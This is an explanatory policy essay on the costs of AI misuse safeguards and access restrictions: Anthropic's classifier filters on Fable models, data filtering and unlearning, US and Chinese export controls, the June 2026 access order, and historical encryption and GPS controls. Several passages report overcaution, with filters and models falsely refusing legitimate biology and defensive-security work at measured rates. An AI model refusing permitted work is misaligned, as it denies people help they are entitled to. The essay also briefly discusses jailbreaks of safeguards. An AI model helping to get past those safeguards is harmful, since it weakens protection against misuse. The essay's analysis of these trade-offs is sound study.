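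When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. The next day, a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" and got an answer from an older model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question normally.

Anthropic acknowledged at launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. It later explained that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter. That delay would not have helped biologists, who would have waited with everyone else, and programmers and lawyers would have lost weeks of use for no benefit. The broad filter was therefore better than a general delay, though much worse for biologists than a precise filter would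 have been.

Most blocked users still got an answer from the older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex, so a student asking about enzymes probably lost almost nothing, while a laboratory that wanted help with a long drug-design project may have lost most of what made the new model useful.

The loss in advanced hacking work is clearer. Anthropic reports that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 intervened so consistently in the company's hacking tests that the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. For these tasks, a security specialist without vetted access got essentially no benefit from the newer model.

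Several details add to the loss, as Anthropic explains. After one blocked request, the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back. The original text may then trigger the filter again. The older model has its own safeguards and may refuse too. Companies that connect their software directly to Fable get no substitute answer unless they have set up a fallback, so an automated process can stop. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology filter stops before the model has written anything. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but a biologist whose request is blocked by mistake pays as well.

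### Why a low overall rate can hide a large loss

Anthropic reported at launch that the filters intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it isn't a false-refusal rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05 percent in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because a session can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.05 percent chance of being blocked, a session of 100 requests would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one block. People who give a model long tasks will therefore notice a filter more often than people who ask single questions, even if the filter is equally accurate for both.

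The bigger problem is that an average over all users doesn't show which users are interrupted. If 2 percent of sessions concern biology and a filter interrupts all of those and no others, the overall rate is only 2 percent, but biologists are interrupted every time they ask about their field.

Anthropic expected this kind of concentration from another safeguard, which limited help with developing advanced AI models. It published an estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organisations with average usage, the safeguard would affect about 30 percent of their requests. These organisations probably use the model more than average, which would make the share smaller but still far above 0.03 percent. The estimate applied to the hidden version of the safeguard,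 which Anthropic replaced within two days.

Developers also publish how often their models refuse harmless but sensitive requests. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, the model refused none of these requests without product instructions, and 0.34 percent with the instructions used in Anthropic's chat application. The test covered 16 subject areas in seven languages. But Anthropic ran it without the extra filters that customers encounter, so it shows only that the model itself rarely refuses such requests. Nearly all the false refusals that Fable users complain about must come from the filters.

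Independent evidence suggests that false refusals are much more common in security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help with making systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malicious software. The requests came from students defending their own networks in a competition, so almost all of these refusals were false. The study predates Fable 5 and measured refusals by the models themselves, so its figures can't be used as estimates for Fable's filters.

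Evidence about Fable 5 itself is less systematic. Pixee's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports early tests by Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. Lee found that the filter sent routine defensive work, including incident response and forensics, to Opus 4.8. Incident response is on Anthropic's own list of benign uses, so these redirections seem to have been mistakes or part of the safety margin.

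Anthropic still tells professional biology researchers and drug developers that Fable 5 and 5.1 aren't recommended for their work. For biologists, this advice is more informative than any overall false-refusal rate. Even a rate based on the requests they send would understate their loss, because many will have stopped trying to use the models.

### How Fable's filters changed

Anthropic has adjusted the filters several times since June. Apart from the stricter hacking filter in July, the changes reduced the number of interventions.

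| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launches with broad filters | Interventions in fewer than 5 percent of sessions |
| July | Stricter hacking filter | More interruptions to ordinary coding |
| August | New rules and training for the biology filter | About 85 percent fewer biology interventions |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60 percent fewer hacking-related interventions per coding session |
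| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60 percent fewer hacking blocks and 40 percent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

If the biology reductions apply to similar traffic, the filter now intervenes about 9 percent as often as at launch (15 percent of the original level, reduced by a further 40 percent). The two hacking reductions would together leave interventions at about 16 percent of their level before September. Both are large improvements, but we can't tell how often the filter still blocks a biologist or security specialist without knowing the original rate in each field.

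The August update mainly helped students, medical staff and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic revised the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment on them, and then retrained the classifier. It checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so an 85 percent reduction in interventions could still leave a virologist with almost no access.

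Fewer interventions also don't necessarily mean that a classifier is more accurate. Kelly, who writes for the AI company Waxell, says the September change cut false positives by 60 percent, but Anthropic's figure was for all interventions. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 users look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write. Anthropic still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run.

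This rule uses the kind of file as a clue to the user's intent. A company that makes a program has its source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. The clue is useful but imperfect. Attackers can also read open-source code, and a hospital that relies on an old program may have only the compiled version. If the supplier has gone out of business, the hospital has a good reason to look for flaws itself.

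There is some evidence that the filters also became more precise. In tests, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer purely defensive coding sessions than Fable 5, and in a separate test its classifiers caught essentially all the harmful hacking examples. It still blocked more of the defensive sessions than Opus 5 did, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as those of 5.1, even though 5.2 blocks even less.

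Improved models can bring new restrictions. Opus 5 has much the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8, but the more capable Opus 5.5 has biology filters similar to Fable's. Some of a virologist's requests to Opus 5.5 will therefore be sent to Opus 5 instead. Virologists keep the help they already had, but they benefit less than other users from progress in AI.

### The November pause

Precise filters also matter to people who never trigger them, because a developer may hold back a model until its filter is good enough. Anthropic did this with the first Mythos model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held it back for four months for safety.

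The pause on general releases that Amodei announced on 30 November has a similar effect, because it is meant to last until Anthropic gets better at preventing misuse. Business Today reports that the pause covers some of the company's frontier models. Models already on sale, including Fable 5.2, remain available.

Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the postponed launches to safeguards that aren't strong enough to prevent misuse, so the immediate concern was dangerous requests getting through rather than false refusals. Anthropic could try to catch more misuse by lowering its filters' thresholds, as it did for biology in June, but it would have to accept more false refusals. Waiting would make sense if even a broad filter would miss too much, or if a filter broad enough to be safe would make the model much less useful.

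With a more precise filter, Anthropic could release the models sooner without adding risk. Imprecise filtering therefore now delays access for all would-be users, including lawyers and translators whose requests carry almost no risk. In June, most of these people got the new model immediately, while biologists had to wait.

Most users can keep working with the current models, but they could lose more the longer the pause lasts, and Anthropic has set no date for ending it. The company could help people judge the wait by publishing the standard, such as how much misuse and how many false refusals it would accept in each field.

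Anthropic seems to be using the time, and is moving well over 100 technical employees towards security, alignment and monitoring. It also has a strong commercial reason to finish, and Scripps News quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly". A large AI company loses much more revenue when filter problems hold back a whole model than when a filter frustrates a few thousand virologists. The pause may therefore lead to better filters sooner than complaints from researchers would.

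### Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

A developer can also try to make the model unable to answer dangerous questions. One way is to remove documents containing the dangerous knowledge from the training data. Another is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it can no longer use particular knowledge. Neither method needs a classifier to judge each user's intent, but with both, honest users lose access to the knowledge too.

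O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the first method in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without documents related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of such threats, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about biological threats. Their resistance was over ten times better than that achieved by existing methods applied after training.

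Filtering had a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic experiment by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025). It reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. This removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without a meaningful loss on tests of general ability. These results suggest that filtering data needn't make a model worse at unrelated work, but the models were far smaller than Fable. A larger model may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

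Unlearning can weaken a model's knowledge of subjects related to the one being removed. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used unlearning to reduce one model's score on questions related to biological weapons from 63.7 to 31.2 percent. Its score on a broad test of academic subjects fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent, but its scores in virology and computer security, two of the subjects on that test, fell much further. Like the average rate of interventions, the average test score understates the loss to people who work in those fields.

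Removing knowledge is also harder to reverse for a vetted user. Anthropic can turn off a filter for an approved vaccine laboratory and leave it on for everyone else. If the model never learned virology, the company would need to train another version for the laboratory and protect that version from theft. The laboratory could instead give the model its own papers. *Deep Ignorance* found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, which would help an honest scientist but limit how well the filtering prevents misuse.

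The method seems less promising for hacking. Carlini and colleagues traced Mythos Preview's ability to attack software to general gains in coding and reasoning. A developer could remove documents about known attacks, but the model might still find flaws using its general coding ability. Removing enough knowledge to prevent that would probably make it worse at programming. Dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate in biology, because much of the dangerous work depends on specialised facts and laboratory methods that most users never need.

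### Where open-weight models limit the filters

A strict filter on Fable can't prevent misuse that someone could carry out just as well with an open-weight model like GLM-5.3, which people can run without any filter. It may still stop people who don't know how to run a model themselves.

Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and considers it beneficial to let the model find the rest. Under this rule, the filter should block less as open-weight models improve. If Anthropic were slow to adjust it, defenders who use Fable would lose help that attackers could get elsewhere.

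Open-weight models have to be compared with Anthropic's task by task. If they caught up in hacking but not in virology, Anthropic could reasonably relax its hacking filter and keep its biology filter strict.

Filtering the training data is more useful for open-weight models, because the knowledge is still missing after someone downloads the file. The protection depends on other developers filtering too, since one capable model trained on the full data could provide what the others lack. Someone with enough data and computing power could also teach a filtered model the missing material, although in *Deep Ignorance* this took far more training than undoing earlier safeguards did.

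## Drawing the line by country or nationality

Misuse filters block requests based on their content, but governments can also restrict AI according to where people live, where their employer is headquartered or which passport they hold. Such limits are easy to write, and they make some sense if the main danger is a hostile state. But they affect everyone in the restricted group, most of whom have nothing to do with that state.

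### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set out this system, is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule put countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could keep buying chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under the existing strict controls. The rest, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), could buy a limited number of chips. A White House fact sheet (2025) gives the main figures, counted in the advanced chips of the time.

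| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Companies based in the 18 allied countries | None for use in those countries |
| Small orders from the middle group | About 1,700 chips without a licence, not counted towards the national cap |
| Larger orders from the middle group | 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the US |
| Vetted companies based in the middle group | 320,000 chips over two years |
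| Embargoed countries | Existing strict controls |

The allies' exemption depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where the chips were, so a Brazilian company couldn't qualify by opening a data centre in Germany. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this kind of condition because Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries.

The rule also required American developers to get a licence before sending the weights of their most advanced closed models abroad, and to store those weights securely. Open-weight models were exempt, so a developer needed a licence to put a closed model on a server in Kenya but could have published the same model's weights to the whole world without one. Foreigners could still use closed models through apps and through programming interfaces, which let one company's software send requests to another company's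 model.

The rule acknowledged that it might block benefits such as drug development, climate modelling, personal tutoring and better access to healthcare and food. It also argued that foreign organisations might discover uses that American companies would miss, so the world would get the full benefit of AI only if trusted organisations abroad could obtain chips or models in quantity. The exemption for small orders was meant largely for universities, hospitals and research institutes, and the White House expected it to cover the overwhelming majority of orders.

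In Toner's terms, the rule had a frontier target. The bureau expected the national allocations to be large enough to train any model short of the frontier. It also wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest computing clusters spread around the world. Like other rules with frontier targets, it would mainly have hindered states and large companies, not terrorists.

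### Objections and withdrawal

Some AI companies opposed the rule, most notably the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the research company Kharon. The Trump administration adopted much of their criticism. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome regulation and damaged diplomatic relations by giving dozens of countries "second-tier status".

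Countries might have resented the rule because its list of allies included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. Poland and Portugal are NATO allies and share a single market with Germany, but their companies would have faced caps that German companies wouldn't. The default cap also didn't depend on population, so it allowed one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for about every 200 in Portugal. Larger countries could get more chips through vetted companies, but only by accepting American security standards.

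Buyers who reached a cap might also have turned to Chinese chips. Commerce seems to have taken this possibility seriously, because on the day it withdrew the rule it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. A country that switched would have given up some performance, and the US would no longer have been able to monitor what that country was building.

Supporters could reply that 50,000 chips was far more than most countries wanted to buy, and that a country that wanted more had two ways to get them. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many useful projects the caps would have stopped or how much smuggling they would have prevented.

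### American chip policy now

Older controls stayed in force after the withdrawal. They required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a buyer anywhere in the world whose parent company was based in China or another embargoed country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Meanwhile, the administration promoted sales to everyone else through its American AI Exports Program, which encourages companies to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad.

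These controls left a large gap, since a Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could rent them in another country. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere to Chinese customers. The company is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

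On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued a rule to close the gap. Sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from embargoed countries. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, which preserves one common and fairly harmless use.

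The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because Commerce thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up somewhere forbidden. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule as well. The controls still don't cover less advanced chips, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes President Trump calling their sale "a good thing, not a bad thing".

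Most of the countries that the Diffusion Rule would have capped are better off under this policy, because they have no cap. The five named countries may be worse off in one respect. An Indonesian university that wanted a few hundred advanced chips would have needed no licence under the Diffusion Rule, but now seems to need one, and officials will decide each application individually. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt, so the university may find it easier to rent chips from an American cloud company in Indonesia than to buy its own. By renting, it would keep most of the benefit but depend more on a foreign supplier.

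Enforcement will depend on whether data centres can find out who owns their customers. The rule requires them to trace both direct and indirect owners, which is hard if a customer hides behind a chain of shell companies. Still, a data centre that rents out 750 advanced chips can examine a contract and a large bill, so it knows much more about its customers than a company that sells chatbot subscriptions does.

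### The June order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 became public, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to that model and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig believes this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

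The export control applied to people inside the country because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if the technology never crosses a border. Universities and engineering companies have long had to deal with this rule, but they usually know who their staff are.

Anthropic didn't know its users' citizenship. An online account might reveal a payment card, an email address and an approximate location, but these look much the same for a Canadian engineer in Seattle and an American colleague. Business customers make the problem harder, because their software may send requests for thousands of employees through one account. Greenberg Traurig warned these customers that they might have to stop foreign staff from using any internal tool that sent requests to the two models. The order took effect immediately, leaving Anthropic no time to build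 a nationality check, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The directive gave no details of the danger. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department that people could jailbreak the models. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) describes a wider fear in Washington that military intelligence agencies in China or Russia could misuse the models.

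There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on such a warning. Officials couldn't be sure how much the jailbreak unlocked, and if it had unlocked everything, a hostile agency could have used a Mythos-class model against American power or water systems. Avoiding that would have justified a few weeks without a new model. But a jailbreak works just as well for American criminals, whom the order didn't mention, and a foreign intelligence agency could easily open an account in an American's name.

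Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but only under a law with clear and fair procedures.

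Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its later tests with the government and Amazon supported its account of the jailbreak. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the original and the new safeguards were very strong.

On 26 June the government let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Checking where an organisation is based is much easier than checking every user's citizenship, so this was a more practical line to draw. That line excluded the foreign members of Project Glasswing, whose return Anthropic was still negotiating when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. It also promised officials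 early access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

Economists measured what users lost after Italy blocked ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have done the same for this interruption. Most users probably lost little, because it lasted about 19 days, Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, and, as Stamos pointed out, hardly anyone had built Fable 5 into important systems yet. Security teams that used Mythos 5 had more to lose, because no public model was as good at finding flaws, although they may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview.

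### When a provider can't tell users apart

The shutdown was much blunter than the filter in the earlier worked example. The filter scored 95 on the first part of Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio. The shutdown scores 1, because turning a model off for everyone stops all legitimate use as well as all misuse.

A perfect nationality check wouldn't have improved the score much. Suppose 90 percent of would-be attackers and 80 percent of honest users were foreign nationals. Barring all foreigners would then score about 1.1 (90 divided by 80). A product sold around the world has mostly foreign customers, so being foreign is weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

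A narrower ban, on citizens of a few hostile states, would score better if nobody evaded it. If those citizens made up 30 percent of attackers but only 1 percent of honest users, the score would be 30. Evasion would lower it, because attackers who work for a state are among the people best able to borrow or steal an identity. An honest student from one of those states would probably just lose access.

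Advance notice would also have reduced the harm. With a week to prepare, Anthropic might have kept the models running for companies that could vouch for their staff. AI companies could collect proof of citizenship from users now, in case of another order. But Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them would have to hand over identity documents, including the Americans whom the order was never meant to affect. Once such a system existed, a government could exclude a nationality with almost no burden on its own citizens, so it might do so more readily.

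### "Picking the customers"

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer another model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to ensure that such models had adequate safeguards.

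The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI sent the government their names and received feedback on them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that approval was happening customer by customer. He wrote publicly that a period of extra safety testing "is not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It cooperated because it thought doing so was the fastest way to a wide release.

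That turned out to be right, or at least the wait was short. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after the government gave OpenAI what Fortune (2026) calls a green light. Nobody lost a tool they were already using, so the 13-day delay probably did less harm than the sudden loss of Fable 5 would have done if people had come to rely on it.

But the preview held back all three sizes of GPT-5.6, not just the dangerous one. Terra, the middle size, had about the same general ability as the public GPT-5.5 at half the price. A small company that wanted to use Terra to sort its invoices had to choose between waiting and paying twice as much for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the smaller models had also improved at hacking, which gives some reason for caution, but releasing them first might still have preserved much of the benefit.

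Altman complained about power as well as delay. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) quote Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the Wharton business school, calling the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". They also quote Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who objected to the lack of consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Other critics complained, as Stamos did about the June order, that officials had published no criteria, and that a company left off the list couldn't appeal.

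OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and the government was still writing a proper testing framework. But two weeks earlier, officials had forced a competitor to take its best models offline, so refusing must have looked risky. Altman's objection also partly applies to OpenAI, which picks the customers for its own restricted cyber models. But a customer rejected by one developer can try another, whereas a government can keep that customer out of all of them.

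### China's draft controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need a licence to transfer the weights or source code of certain advanced models abroad. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on "important data". This is a legal term for information that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked. The controls would also apply to models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage.

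Installing a restricted model on an overseas server would count as an export, though a Chinese company that owned the server might get a licence automatically. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that foreigners could still use the same model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Until the list is final, companies have to register transfers of the technologies in advance.

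China's commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason for the draft, including attacks on critical infrastructure by people who don't work for any state. Keeping models on their developers' servers could help prevent such misuse. But the draft also protects a Chinese industry that is becoming more competitive, and the same package covers solar and biomedical technology, so misuse is unlikely to be the only motive.

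| Control | What it restricts | Can foreigners use the model through an app? |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Chips and closed weights, by country | Yes |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Any access by foreign nationals | No, and in practice Americans couldn't either |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | Customers not on an approved list | Only through an approved partner |
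| US chip rule, November 2026 | Chips, by country and by customers' ownership | Yes |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Transfer and overseas installation of some models | Yes |

The three rules that officials drafted with some care all restrict what a country can own or build and leave ordinary use alone. This preserves most of the everyday benefit and requires no identity checks on users. But the rules do less against a foreign criminal, who can also use the app, so preventing misuse depends on the developer's filters.

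Chinese open-weight models are an important substitute for people whom American restrictions shut out. The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for new open-source exports. Little will change if Beijing grants those licences freely, but if it starts refusing them for the largest models, people who can't use American models and can't send their data to China will have fewer models to choose from.

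### What poorer countries lose

The poorest countries would have lost little from the Diffusion Rule's caps. If an advanced chip costs $30,000, reaching the cap of 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. Malawi would not have bought that many. The caps would have mattered more to countries such as India and Brazil, which have enough money and engineers to build large AI industries.

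Limits on hosted access are different, because a health ministry without a data centre can still use a strong model over the internet, often cheaply. Suppose a clinic uses GPT-5.6 in 1,000 consultations a month, and each takes 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At the launch prices that Roytburg and Nolan report, this would cost about $30 a month with the largest model and $6 with the smallest. A nationality ban would block the clinic's access even if it were willing to pay.

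Poorer countries may also have fewer ways to replace a model they lose access to. A bank in Frankfurt can switch to another supplier or hire specialists, while a clinic in a poorer country may have used the model because it had no specialist. But the clinic will probably take longer to adopt the newest models, so a delay of a few weeks would do it little harm, and most of the harm would come from long or repeated exclusions.

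### Sharing the benefits

There are several ways to give excluded countries some of the benefits without giving them the restricted technology. Hosted access is the simplest, and both the Diffusion Rule and China's draft depend on it. It lets people choose their own uses, which matters because outsiders can't predict them all. But medical uses may require sending patients' records abroad, which some laws forbid. The Diffusion Rule's vetted data centres could have partly solved this by serving hospitals and governments from within the country.

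Credits make access cheaper, but as the clinic's bill suggests, the price of access is often a small part of the cost of using AI. Training staff or adapting a model to a local language may cost far more. Credits for renting chips could be more valuable than credits for using a finished model, since researchers in Ghana could then train a model on data about local crops or diseases and keep the result. So far the largest schemes favour rich countries. OpenAI's billion-dollar security credit scheme, for example, starts in the United States.

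A developer can also keep the model and share what it produces, as with the Firefox repairs. This is the safest option for dangerous capabilities. The benefits also last, because nobody can take away a country's knowledge of how to make a vaccine. But the countries receiving the results usually don't choose the problems, and companies have little commercial reason to work on diseases that mainly affect poor people. Health ministries could submit problems to a developer, which would run its restricted biology model on them and return the results after a safety review.

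Governments can also trade access for cooperation. The Diffusion Rule offered to double a country's chip cap if its government aligned its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The nuclear bargain similarly promises help with peaceful uses to states that give up weapons. The chip offer gave countries a reason to prevent smuggling, but it based the extra chips on alignment with Washington rather than on need.

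These schemes can deliver a large share of the benefits, and may be enough for a clinic or a school, but they don't remove the dependence. In a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the author worries that American policy is moving towards a system in which a country needs the White House's approval to build critical digital infrastructure or train its own frontier models. A Chinese university has reasons to present American policy in a bad light, but the concern is fair. It also applies to Beijing, whose own draft would make some overseas projects depend on its approval.

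Interruptions alone may do little harm. If a hospital had a 5 percent chance each year of losing its model for 19 days, as Anthropic's customers did, it would lose about a quarter of one percent of its use on average. The threat of interruption matters more, because a government that knows its hospitals and tax offices could lose their software in an afternoon may give way in a trade dispute, or decide not to build anything important on foreign AI and forgo the benefits.

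Suppliers could reduce this fear by promising a notice period before any shutdown, though a company's promise can't bind its government. A country can protect itself better by using suppliers from more than one country and keeping a tested open-weight model on its own machines. That model would be some months behind the best ones, but good enough for most work. Running it would take few enough chips to fall well within the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders. Under the rules of late 2026, though, an Indonesian hospital that bought those chips would probably need an American licence. If China adopts its draft, the developer of the next large model might also need a Chinese licence to supply it.

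## What earlier controls on dual-use technologies cost their legitimate users

Some government controls on earlier dual-use technologies are old enough for their costs to be visible. In their essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption and nuclear weapons as warnings. Satellite navigation and medical opioids are also useful examples. The US government deliberately ended its control on satellite navigation, on a timetable, while controls on medical opioids still leave millions of people in pain.

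### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War nearly all its users were military, so the US government classed it as a munition and required a licence for each foreign customer. Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that licences could take months, and that a company selling through resellers often couldn't name the final buyer. Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent the method that secures online shopping, and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that wanted to export.

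As computers spread, officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by its strength. This failed because encryption strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough for a top-secret message. From 1992, products got quick approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to break than a 40-bit one. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month, and many business plans have to stay secret for longer than that.

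Americans lost security too, although the rules covered only exports. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a second, stronger version at home would have been expensive, and it would have shown foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold everyone the weak version.

Some of the harm came long after the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. Web software kept an "export mode", which used weak keys, because some programs still depended on it. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which someone between a browser and a website tricks both into using that mode. The attacker could then break the key in about seven hours for $100. According to *FREAK Attack* (2015), a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, about 12 percent of popular websites were vulnerable, including the public site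 of the National Security Agency, which had pushed for weak exports. Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described a similar attack that initially worked against 8.4 percent of the million most popular domains. Engineers had had 15 years to remove export mode, so the policy doesn't deserve all the blame, but the people who designed it probably didn't consider this harm.

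The controls on encryption mainly benefited intelligence agencies. Their equipment has to determine in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording, and this is much harder if most messages are encrypted, even weakly. Diffie and Landau think the controls kept encryption from being widely used for forty of their fifty years. What the agencies learned as a result is mostly secret, so outsiders can't compare it with what everyone else lost.

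By the 1990s, people disagreed about whether foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that anyone could download the code from sites outside the United States. Supporters of the controls replied that American products were better, citing a Commerce Department survey whose analysis of foreign systems was blacked out in the public version. Both sides may have been right, because a capable programmer could get strong encryption easily, but an ordinary company that bought finished software usually got whatever its supplier was allowed to export.

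The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government eased the rules first for banks, then for insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, and finally for most customers after a technical review. Online commerce had created a demand for encryption that officials couldn't ignore, and programmers around the world were writing open-source encryption software, which left no single manufacturer to regulate. When the programmer Philip Zimmermann came under investigation over his encryption program, MIT Press printed the code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government didn't challenge it. The armed forces also wanted to buy cheap commercial software, and they needed it to be secure.

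Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell retail products almost freely after a single review, but they still needed a licence for many sales to foreign governments. Officials now based their decisions mostly on who the customer was rather than on how strong the product was.

### Satellite navigation

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast one signal for the armed forces and a simpler one for civilians. The designers expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres, but in tests it was nearly as accurate as the military one. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the Defense Department deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate from 25 March 1990 by varying the satellites' clocks, and it could also broadcast false information about their orbits. Military receivers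 held keys that let them remove the errors.

Access depended only on having a key, so nobody had to judge what a user intended. But an ambulance without a key got the same poor signal as an enemy missile. Among people without keys, the control would score about 1 on Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio, no better than switching a model off for everyone.

The deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal also hindered the American forces it was meant to help. During the Gulf War and the start of the 1994 operation in Haiti, they didn't have enough military receivers, so the government turned the degradation off. The enemy therefore had access to the accurate signal in wartime, when denying it mattered most.

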